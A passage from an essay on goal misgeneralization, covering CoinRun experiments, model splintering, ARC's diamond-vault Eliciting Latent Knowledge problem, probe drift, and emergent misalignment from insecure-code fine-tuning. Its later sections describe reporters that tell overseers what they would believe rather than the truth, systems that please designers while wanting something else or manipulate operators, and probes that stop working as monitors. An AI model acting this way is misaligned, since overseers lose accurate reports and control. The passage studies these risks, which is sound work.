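| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

An agent that only goes right hits the coin 55.50% of the time, so the researchers count only the improvement over that rate. The improvement is 3.6 percentage points for the standard agent, 9.9 for the agent that pursues both candidate goals, and 16.2 after a human answers. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

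ACE is very close to what MIRI asked for, because it produces two interpretations and asks a person to choose. The version that pursues both is also a simple form of the conservative agent. The abstract says ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment", but that doesn't quite fit the best result, which relied on a person saying which reward was right. That answer provided only one bit of information, but one bit was all ACE needed to choose between two goals.

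The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many of those misses come from a poor idea of the goal rather than a lack of skill.

ACE is also proprietary, which is a bigger problem. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain how it arrives at its two candidates, which is the difficult part. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the experiment from the paper, and there seems to be no independent replication. The closest thing to an outside check is in a footnote, where the paper reports that a researcher who worked on the original CoinRun experiment found the scoring method reasonable. That supports the scoring method but doesn't confirm the result.

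Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported for Fortune that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data, but in the paper a person chooses the objective, and a footnote leaves automatic selection to later work. It is hard to see how the unrewarded images alone could have settled the choice, since both candidates fit everything the agent had seen. Armstrong told Kahn that half of the 50 levels already gave good progress. The company wanted a system to find the right objective the first time it meets something unlike its training examples.

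### Training on the missing cases

Designers can try to remove the ambiguity before training ends, rather than have the agent ask a person during use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with an adversary that selects levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its score falls far short of the best possible score.

In the basic setting, its theorem that this protects against goal misgeneralization relies on the policy being able to observe which level it is in. Some policy is therefore optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels, however the mixture changes after training.

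Ordinary training lacks this protection because it considers only the average loss, which stays small when the levels that separate the goals are rare.

The experiments used small maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training misgeneralized until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of the regret method already generalized correctly at 1%.

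The trained agents fell short of the theorem for two reasons. The simpler adversary can only replay levels that the ordinary generator has already produced, so it has few useful levels to replay when those that distinguish the goals are very rare. A more advanced adversary, ACCEL, also edits levels to make new ones, but in the main experiments its edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into one that distinguishes the goals. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the generator never produced such a level.

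The other reason is that regret is hard to measure. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner and has never found the cheese in some level. Both scores are zero, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret may be close to 1. In the game with keys and chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

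The researchers also tried an exact measure, using a separate program to compute the best possible score in each level. With this measure, ACCEL was robust in all three games whenever any levels distinguished between the goals. Such a program is feasible for a small maze but would be much harder to write for most real tasks.

The method does not involve asking anyone about the goal, because it relies on the reward function to judge every case it finds. The paper argues that the approach should improve as systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary would be better at finding rare levels. That would be an advantage over methods that depend on a learner's ignorance, but it would also make it more important for the reward to be right in strange cases.

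Brown and Young's forecasts of an agent's choices from its training history could also help show designers early on that a training plan leaves the goal ambiguous. So far the forecasts cover only small mazes with coloured objects, and someone still has to decide whether the predicted goal is the intended one.

### An agent that asks too late

If designers can't simulate levels where the possible goals call for different behavior, the agent will first encounter them after deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could ask for help at that point. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, stood in for a human supervisor and chose the first agent's next move whenever it asked for help. They ran each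 experiment on 1,000 levels.

The simplest signal for asking is uncertainty about what to do. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every possible move. The researchers tried five measures based on the agent's preferences among moves, such as the probability of the most likely move and how evenly the agent spread its probability. They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, they might find the value that the agent's highest probability fell below in 20% of training steps, then have the agent ask whenever its highest probability was below that value.

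Asking for help always worked better than getting none, and the five measures did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level hadn't ended, and rarely when it passed the coin halfway along.

This makes sense if the agent was following a single rule. "Go right" still determines the move when the coin is misplaced, so the agent had no reason to become uncertain about its move. A KWIK learner with both hypotheses would have asked at that moment, because it asks when its possible goals conflict, whereas this agent asks only when it is uncertain which move to make.

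Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a separate model that scores how unusual an observation is compared with those from training. It did only slightly better than the earlier measures when given the screen image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of the image, taken from the network's second-to-last layer.

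They then compared all of these with an agent that asked for help at random. Random asking clearly beat the measures based on moves and did about as well as the anomaly detector. The researchers suspect this is because random asking spreads the questions through the level, so the agent gets some guidance before it has passed the coin. On this evidence, the improvement came mostly or entirely from the expert's help rather than from noticing the ambiguity. The help consisted only of moves, so the agent didn't learn which goal was right and would need help again in the next level.

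To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more systems on the random-coin levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method, but this training isn't a realistic option because it requires access to the new situation in advance. The system that saw the screen asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't.

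The other system received only the first agent's internal representation. It asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was in view and in 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many coins were and the expert could guide the landing. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's representation doesn't include the coin.

The evidence for that is indirect. A system may ignore information it could have used, and the researchers examined only one layer. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so it may have responded to coins a little. But the explanation is plausible. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with cheese in varying places, and it had channels that tracked the cheese. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that knew where that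 end was could learn nothing more from seeing the coin.

If Trinh and colleagues are right, no rule based on this agent's internal state could lead it to ask about the coin. KWIK requires the learner's set of hypotheses to include the right one, and "reach the coin" can't be in that set if nothing in the learner's model corresponds to a coin.

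## Where did the question of changing world-models go?

A CoinRun agent with no internal representation of the coin would have a small version of the ontology problem, because a goal has to refer to something in the system's model. MIRI's 2016 agenda had no heading for that problem, but a few theorists kept working on it. Stuart Armstrong and John Wentworth each restated it in 2020, and a December 2021 report turned it into a question about trained networks.

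### From one imperfect model to the next

Armstrong, who later co-founded the company behind ACE, used the term *model splintering* for when a concept that is clear in one model of the world becomes ambiguous in a better one. For example, people once treated honour as a single quality but now distinguish several qualities that don't always go together, so a rule that rewards honour no longer has one obvious meaning. *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides by Armstrong, lists the steps from Aristotle's physics to Newton's, Einstein's and quantum theory as splintering of physical models.

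Armstrong wanted to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, without assuming a perfect model at the end. AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every program, would move from classical to quantum hypotheses without flagging the change as unusual, since it only updates the probabilities of programs. Armstrong thought a system should become cautious or ask for help at exactly this step.

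In his formal version, a model has a set of features *F*, a set of environments *E* in which it works, and a rule *Q* that gives the probability of some features given others. A refined model comes with a map *q* that turns a new description *e* back into an old one by dropping the extra detail. If *R* is the old reward, a new reward *R*\* has to satisfy

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

in the situations that the old model covered.

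Usually many rewards in the new model match the old one. Armstrong borrows Yudkowsky's invented "rubes", which are red, smooth, dark cubes, and "bleggs", which are blue, furry, glowing eggs. Suppose the old reward gives a point for each red object. In a model that records all four features, we could count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, or take any weighted average of the four counts, and get the same total for every collection of rubes and bleggs. These rewards disagree about a red, furry, dark cube. It earns 1 point if only redness counts, 0 if only smoothness counts, and 0.75 if all four features count equally, so the reward has splintered.

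The order in which a system learns can hide an ambiguity in its goal. Suppose every red object in training was a cube. If the system explores the wider world while tracking only colour, and later starts to track shape, "count red things" seems clear at every step. But if it compares its final model directly with the training cases, it finds that "count cubes" fits them just as well. Armstrong therefore recommended comparing each new model with the original training situation, not with the previous model.

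*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's name for extending a concept beyond the situations where it was clear. ACE's choice between the coin and the right-hand wall was an attempt at this. Armstrong saw distributional shift and a change of model as one problem, because either can leave a system with several reasonable ways to extend an old concept.

One commenter thought the connection between distributional shift and splintering was weak. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs, sorts them by colour, and then receives a picture of a white cat. Its inputs have changed, but it still describes pictures with the same features. On this view, a shift happens to a system, whereas a system can cause its own splintering. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered if the same remedies might help with both. The commenter agreed that the same remedies would mostly help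 once the problem had started, but said that prevention differs. Designers can avoid a shift by improving an agent's surroundings, but to avoid dangerous splintering they have to change how the system learns.

### What human goals refer to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) applies the question to cases where the old model is in a person's head rather than in the machine. Someone may want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out. People infer most of the things they value, like this one, rather than observing them directly. Wentworth calls such things *latent variables*.

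He models a person as choosing the action with the highest expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* includes the latent variables of the person's world-model. A helpful machine should increase *u* itself, not the person's estimate of *u*. But *u* is defined only in terms of the person's model, and some of the model's variables may not correspond to anything real. His extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the machine can't make them happy, and persuading the person that the ghosts are happy isn't what the person wanted.

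The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. Trees are an easier case, because even an alien with a very different model would probably notice that the same pattern occurs in many places. A machine could adopt the person's model, but it may then predict badly. If it uses a better model instead, there may be nothing in that model for the person's values to apply to.

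This is close to de Blanc's question about translating a goal between models, except that here the two models exist at the same time and neither has to change. It also produces ambiguity. Suppose a machine asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, and they give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The rankings fit both "avoid mass killings" and "keep mass killings out of the news".

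### The diamond behind the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this kind of ambiguity in a trained network. Unlike the game papers, it openly continues MIRI's work. It cites de Blanc, Soares and the Arbital page on ontology identification, and credits MIRI's researchers with taking up the problem long before.

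*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A network called the *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people like. A clever enough sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

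The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its internal computation in some sense contains information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't judge.

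This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. A few invented cases show where they differ.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
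| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a crude photograph in front of the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering that no person could detect | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get those right. If the labellers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

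The report describes translation by treating the predictor and the human as each using a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator would search those points for the diamond, then check which of the person's values matches its location.

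### How a mismatch makes the ambiguity worse

Soares's learner could ask its operators about a case where two rules disagree, but the operators themselves would give the wrong answer in the case in the last row of the table.

Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, deliberately fool another, and supply the label. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, will match it. The second reporter fails only when the tampering relies on something no human understands, and no human operator can label those cases.

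They next suppose that people could adopt whatever model predicts the videos best. But this model may have no variable for the diamond, in which case people using it could predict the video without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. The attempt to resolve an ambiguity would then lead back to the ontology problem.

Another option is to prefer simpler reporters. If the predictor represents the world as ordinary objects, the direct translator only has to look up the diamond, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But this preference can fail if the predictor represents the world at a lower level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator always takes a million parameters, while the direct translator takes 10,000 for objects and ten times more for each step down to molecules, atoms and fields. The translator is simpler for objects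 and molecules, the two are equal for atoms, and the simulator is simpler for fields. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. They don't expect the mismatch to be this tidy, and they worry most about networks that represent the world in ways people wouldn't recognize as abstractions at all.

Inductive ambiguity and ontology mismatch therefore have different roles in this argument. The ambiguity is that two reporters fit the same answers. The mismatch can cause training to produce the wrong reporter and can leave people unable to supply the answer that would correct it.

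One of the report's more successful ideas is to check a reporter's answers for strange patterns across many cases. Suppose some pattern of memory use gives a 49% chance that the camera has been corrupted, and there is separately a 1% chance that the system stops the robber. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the memory pattern considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never both. If the two were unrelated, they should coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports the true 49% and 1%, and its answers don't show this discrepancy. But a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass the check, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that this would always take more computation than translating.

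In practice, they would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any reported tampering. This resembles the conservative agent in CoinRun that acts only when its possible goals agree. The method doesn't need a person to judge the hard cases, but at least one reporter has to detect the tampering.

The report leaves out two parts of the older worry. The first is borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. The report describes model splintering as this "other half" of ontology identification. The second is a system whose model changes as it learns, though the report's authors regard this difference as mostly one of framing.

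I think their own argument shows that it can be more than that. They compare the direct translator to a dictionary for one particular predictor, and point out that many changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator would keep working, because it needs only the actions and the videos. They hoped to exploit this difference by penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. But in a system that keeps learning, the same difference would put the direct translator at a disadvantage, because each revision of the model could break it and leave the human simulator intact.

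### What a solution would imply

ARC asked for comments on ontology identification, and one response explored what would follow if somebody automated it. The response requires that an automatic method's reporter never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may make the opposite mistake. If the reporter learns from a set of easy cases, it must also correctly answer "yes" to at least one case outside that set.

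This second requirement is stronger than it sounds, because the method can be repeated. Suppose the right answer is "yes" in 600 cases outside the easy set. The method finds at least one of them, and because its "yes" is always right, we can add that case to the training data and run the method again. If it succeeds every time, it will find all 600 in at most 600 rounds.

According to the response, such a method would eventually have to extend human concepts to very unfamiliar situations, and how to extend them depends on what people care about. If a robot surgeon turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem perfectly healthy but would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would still be a diamond for any purpose its owner has. It is puzzling how a method trained only on answers to factual questions could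 have learned that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

The argument doesn't prove impossibility, as noted in the response. The response doesn't show that the repetition would converge, and it relies on the assumption that someone can keep finding new predictors whose computations contain the information needed for the next step.

Critics replied that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" to questions without a clear answer. A planner could then look for a future in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Another reader objected that the argument seemed to change which cases it covered. It began with only cases where the question had a definite answer, but its conclusion concerned cases where the question's meaning was in doubt. A third suggested that the process might stop at a smaller set of cases that were clearly not too far from the training data.

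The paper answered that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of human values. The dog example supports this, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous in it. Still, we could ask more narrowly whether the dog will be able to digest its food, and a good reporter could answer without knowing why anyone cares. The critics' objection seems right for ARC's narrow problem, which covers only straightforward questions, but it doesn't show how a system should revise a goal when the old wording is no longer adequate.

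### Could a game show an ontological crisis?

Moving the coin in CoinRun changes the world but not the agent's network. To show an ontological crisis, experimenters would have to keep the levels the same and change the agent's model.

An ordinary CoinRun agent isn't suitable, partly because it may not have much of a world-model to change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough distributional shifts must have learned a causal world-model. The CoinRun agent failed to adapt, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The 2025 paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate future can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. The CoinRun agent is also unsuitable because reward trains its whole network, so further training with reward could change its goal along with its representations.

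A better test would use an agent closer to Soares's design:

1. Train a world-model to predict the game. Then train a separate rating part to read the model's internal state and give high ratings to states in which the agent has reached the coin.
2. Freeze the rating part. Continue to train the world-model on prediction alone, with a larger network or a different structure, until it represents the levels in a new way.
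3. Test the agent on exactly the same levels as before, with the same coins in the same places.

If the agent still gets the coin, its goal has survived the change. If it wanders, the rating part probably no longer produces useful ratings. The most interesting result would be an agent that avoids the monsters as well as before but reliably goes to something other than the coin, because it would have failed while remaining competent, even though the world had not changed.

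The experimenters would also need to rule out the trivial explanation that the network might store the same information in different coordinates. The frozen rating part would then fail even though the model still had a variable for the coin. If a simple conversion between the old and new states repaired the agent, only the encoding would have changed. The ontology would have changed if, for example, the model tracked small patches of the picture instead of objects. In that case, retraining the rating part on the original labels would show whether Soares's re-binding works.

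I think the test is still worth running, even if a frozen part is bound to fail when all its inputs change. Nobody knows whether the agent would become confused or pursue something else, and the same question about CoinRun was worth an experiment in 2021.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have combined all these steps. Several from 2025 and 2026 come close, mostly by fitting a probe to a language model and checking whether the probe still works after the model changes. A frozen probe resembles the frozen rating part because it applies a fixed rule to the model's internal state.

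In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to a base model and then trained the model further with a reward for coding. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage avoided about half of this drop, leaving the score at 0.792. The researchers caution that these figures don't separate a change of coordinates from a loss of information.

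The drift was much greater in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), where probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A correction that mapped the new internal states onto the old ones restored them. Rotating the coordinates recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery required a more general linear change. Since a linear correction was enough, this looks more like a new encoding of the same information than a new ontology, though it would still disable a monitor that nobody recalibrated.

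Other probes lasted longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe after 400,000 steps of a model's training to forecast the model's performance on standard tests. On the final version, after more than 2.6 million steps, the probe scored about 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports in its title that probes can keep working even when the representation rotates. Its probes detected harmful prompts. How quickly a fixed probe fails evidently depends on the model, the training and what the probe reads.

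A probe can also fail at one point in a network and work at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The probes changed little at the positions of the text, but they transferred only partially to the position where the model forms its answer. So a model may keep a concept after post-training but use that concept differently.

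In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a reversal without any further training. They identified a direction in a model's internal states that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score along this direction from the true answer's score, then added up the differences. The total is positive if the direction still works and negative if it has flipped.

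Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The total stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", even though they had chosen a direction that held up when the model was told to give opposite answers. A goal tied to that direction would have reversed for the questions about consciousness. But the conversation was new input, so the outside situation had changed, and they suggest that the model may have been adapting to a role.

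In all these studies, the probe is the researchers' tool, and the model doesn't use it to choose actions. Agents that build explicit world-models come closer in that respect. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), an agent builds and revises a symbolic model, and its goals are logical formulas that can use only terms in the current model. If a revision removed a term, an old goal that used it would lose its meaning, much like the tool that counts type-6 objects. But the system writes new practice goals for its current model, so it doesn't test whether old goals survive a revision.

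The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026) plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules it has to discover. In one game it filled three cups at once, received no reward, and concluded that filling the cups was not the way to win. It had revised its idea of the goal, but the game's reward still determined what counted as winning. A real crisis would require an agent whose goal has no such outside check.

### A special case or a separate problem?

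In Shah and colleagues' notation, moving the coin in CoinRun changes a trained system's input *x* but not its parameters θ. An ontological crisis changes the part of θ that holds the world-model, even if *x* stays the same.

Someone who sees the crisis as a special case of goal misgeneralization can reply that the definition concerns behaviour, not its cause. A system fits the definition if it could still do the intended task but competently does something else. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent was still learning when it failed, so they evidently didn't require θ to stay fixed. Re-binding the labels also turns much of the ontology problem into ordinary ambiguity, which supports Armstrong's view that the two belong together.

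The human simulator fits the definition too. It answers every training question correctly, then fails when more sophisticated plans produce cases people can't judge. The predictor has the information for the right answer, but the reporter behaves as though its goal were to say what a person would believe. A mismatch between two ontologies contributes to the misgeneralized goal, though neither ontology changes.

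The argument for treating the crisis as distinct is that a system could learn exactly the intended goal and lose it later. The tool for counting diamond was correct for every outcome the atomic model could describe, so it wasn't a proxy that happened to fit the training cases. It failed because the system's model no longer contained the things the tool counted. Afterwards there may be no other goal for an observer to identify, since a system planning for a universe it considers almost certainly unreal might not appear to pursue anything in ours. In that case the definition wouldn't apply.

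A fixed mismatch like the one in ARC's example seems to be a possible cause of goal misgeneralization, while a change of world-model is a separate cause that may or may not produce the same kind of failure. This difference affects how designers should test a system. Moving the coin in thousands of levels can show whether an agent learned the right goal, but not whether the agent will keep that goal when its world-model changes.

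## Does understanding what people want solve the problem?

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin has no notion of what its designers wanted, whereas a language model has learned from so much human writing that it can usually tell what someone means by a request. MIRI's researchers had argued in advance that this understanding would not be enough, though it might seem to solve the problem if the worry in 2015 was that a machine would misunderstand its goal.

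### Knowing an intention and acting on it

Soares opens his report on value learning with a system told to cure cancer. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. A clever system could work out that its designers would object, but Soares argues that knowing this alone wouldn't make it comply. He compares the system to people who use contraceptives. They can understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

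Soares's imagined machine has a world-model *M* and a separate rating part *R*. Suppose *R* gives high ratings to anything that smiles. As *M* improves, it may correctly predict that filling a city with animatronics would horrify the programmers. The prediction doesn't change the plan, because *R* doesn't take their horror into account.

Designers could try to connect the two parts by extracting the operator's preferences from the world-model and adjusting the ratings to match. Soares calls this a "do what I mean" design and thinks something like it will be needed in the long run. But with this design, a system that can influence the operator may give high ratings to actions that make the operator easier to satisfy. For example, if the operator wants a garden that would take a year to grow, it might be quicker to persuade the operator to be happy with a lawn. Designers can't forbid all influence,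 because even a clarifying question affects the person who answers it.

Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in his comment on Arbital. He thought the question raised by ambiguous examples was "about motivation rather than inductive capability". His first reaction was to try to build systems that respect our preferences about how they compute, including when they should stop and ask. A system might predict the answer to a question perfectly without being motivated by its operators' preference that it ask.

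The game experiments couldn't test any of this, because their agents had no understanding of intentions to ignore.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the game with keys and chests, argued that language models should lead some people at MIRI to change their views. He considered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

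Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand human values, and he put a warning to that effect at the top of the post. His argument depends on a distinction between three achievements:

- The system understands human values, perhaps in a way that nobody can access.
- People have an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
- The system is motivated to bring about what that function rates highly.

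The first doesn't guarantee the second, because a system that understands our values might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett calls the second achievement *value identification*. He argues that MIRI had expected both the second and the third to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to the second. People could describe an outcome to it, ask how good the outcome was, and get a usable answer. He agrees that this left the third unsolved.

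Some of Barnett's evidence comes from MIRI itself. Soares wrote in 2015 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task". An Arbital page described a hypothetical function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and suggested that having one would probably solve the whole problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

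A year later, he agreed with a reviewer that the post was important but badly executed, and he restated its main idea. He recalled that around 2015, many people expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, often a mathematical formula, which the AI would pursue rigidly to an extreme. He thought this was a poor description of language models.

### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the important distinction was between getting something into a system's predictions and getting it into its preferences. He considered the second harder, and thought GPT-4 had made progress only on the first. In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but forgets to ask that she survive. He later explained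 in an added note that the complexity of human values matters because it affects how much a designer would have to get a superintelligence to want, and that the essay was not about whether machines could understand those values.

Soares, by contrast, thought the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that would still be good ones when a very powerful system optimized for them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought even finding such concepts was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest was getting a system to aim at anything in particular. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he didn't think the organization had ever considered Barnett's explicit function an important part of the problem.

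The 2015 report partly supports both accounts. It says on its first page that a system has to be built to pursue human intentions as well as understand them, so MIRI didn't invent this distinction after GPT-4. But it also treats extracting preferences as a serious difficulty, and language models have made that look much easier, at least for everyday preferences. Barnett's historical claim seems fair if limited to ordinary human judgement about ordinary outcomes.

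### Why would understanding come more easily?

One argument on MIRI's side is that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A system that is wrong about physics will make bad predictions, and the same faults in its reasoning will probably hurt it in economics too. But a system that doesn't care about people can be as good at both subjects as one that does.

A critic objected that this depends on how people train the system. If half the training examples reward good conduct, the critic argued, training will correct bad conduct just as it corrects false beliefs. The reply was that training can't distinguish a system that wants what its designers want from one that wants something else and expects to get it by pleasing them, because both behave well on every example and receive the same feedback. This is a new version of the old ambiguity, in which the two candidate goals differ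 only in why the system behaves well.

Another commenter considered how hard it is to specify each goal once a system has a good world-model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal takes 510 bits to describe and a proxy takes 500. A learner biased towards simple goals might halve a goal's weight for every extra bit, so the proxy would get 1,024 times the weight of the intended goal. If a much better world-model cut the descriptions to 20 bits and 10 bits, the intended goal would be far easier to describe, but the ratio would stay the same because the proxy would still be 10 bits shorter.

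This argument counters the claim that a better world-model must help, but it doesn't show that the gap stays the same. A language model might represent "what this person meant" so compactly that the intended goal becomes the simpler one. Soares's appeal to simplicity had the same weakness.

Someone else asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Under the behavioural definition of a goal used in the 2022 experiments, GPT-4's behaviour in most ordinary conversations is consistent with the goal of doing what the user means. The claim that it understands but doesn't care can be tested only in cases where it understands what the user means but does something else.

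Barnett's observation has a more practical consequence for inductive ambiguity. If designers find a way to make a language model use its knowledge of what people care about, its questions could cover brains before wind and elevation. That would spare people many irrelevant questions.

### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Since 2025, researchers have been able to make a language model behave worse without any obvious loss of understanding. They do this by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also behaved in toxic and troubling ways when asked general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,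 a programming model.

Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites a version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026.

In the controls, fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the effect, so training on code in general wasn't responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational didn't cause it either, so the vulnerabilities alone can't explain the change. The apparent reason for writing them must matter.

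Without the educational framing, the examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "be malicious". A malicious programmer might give someone code with a hidden flaw, so such code is some evidence for the second rule. The educational framing removes most of that evidence by supplying an innocent explanation. Its role is similar to that of the low-rated animatronic that would have separated Soares's two rules, but here the designers add a purpose to the existing examples instead of adding a new kind of case.

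A CoinRun agent could not have made this mistake, because generalizing from flawed code to malice requires some representation of malice and of why people do things. Understanding people therefore gives a learner more ways to interpret its training examples, including some very bad ones.

It is still unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the original evaluation used only eight questions per model. It tested GPT-4o and 12 open-source models, with repeated training runs. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open-source models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more severely affected (a correlation of 0.67).

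The researchers also saved copies of the models during training and found that the models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early therefore often avoided the misalignment, though in some cases the researchers had to stop when the model had made only 75–87% of its progress on the task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the parameters, to 3% of the usual value. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

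This resembles the two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that do equally well in training but differ elsewhere. Here both can come from the same run, a few steps apart. In one of the paper's examples, models became misaligned after only 40 steps of training on insecure code. Those 40 steps are unlikely to have erased what the models knew about human values. The knowledge probably remained but had less influence on what the models did, as Soares said could happen, though these experiments don't measure the knowledge directly.

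### Does it meet the definition?

The insecure code is not goal misgeneralization, because the model was trained to write it. The bad answers to unrelated questions are a better candidate. Suppose the experimenters intended the model to write insecure code but otherwise remain helpful. Every training example was correct for that goal, and the model, which was helpful shortly before this training, is presumably still capable of being helpful. So far this fits Shah and colleagues' account.

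The difficulty is their other requirement, that the behaviour be consistent with a different goal. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment as the probability of a misaligned answer. A model that sometimes gives such answers has in some sense changed character, but it isn't reliably pursuing anything the way the CoinRun agent reliably went right. The definition in terms of agents and devices is even harder to apply, because a set of separate answers isn't a path towards a goal.

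*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the two as kinds of unintended generalization, which seems right. It adds a third case, a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. That case is further from the definition, because the model may have lost some of its earlier training without acquiring another goal.

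### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

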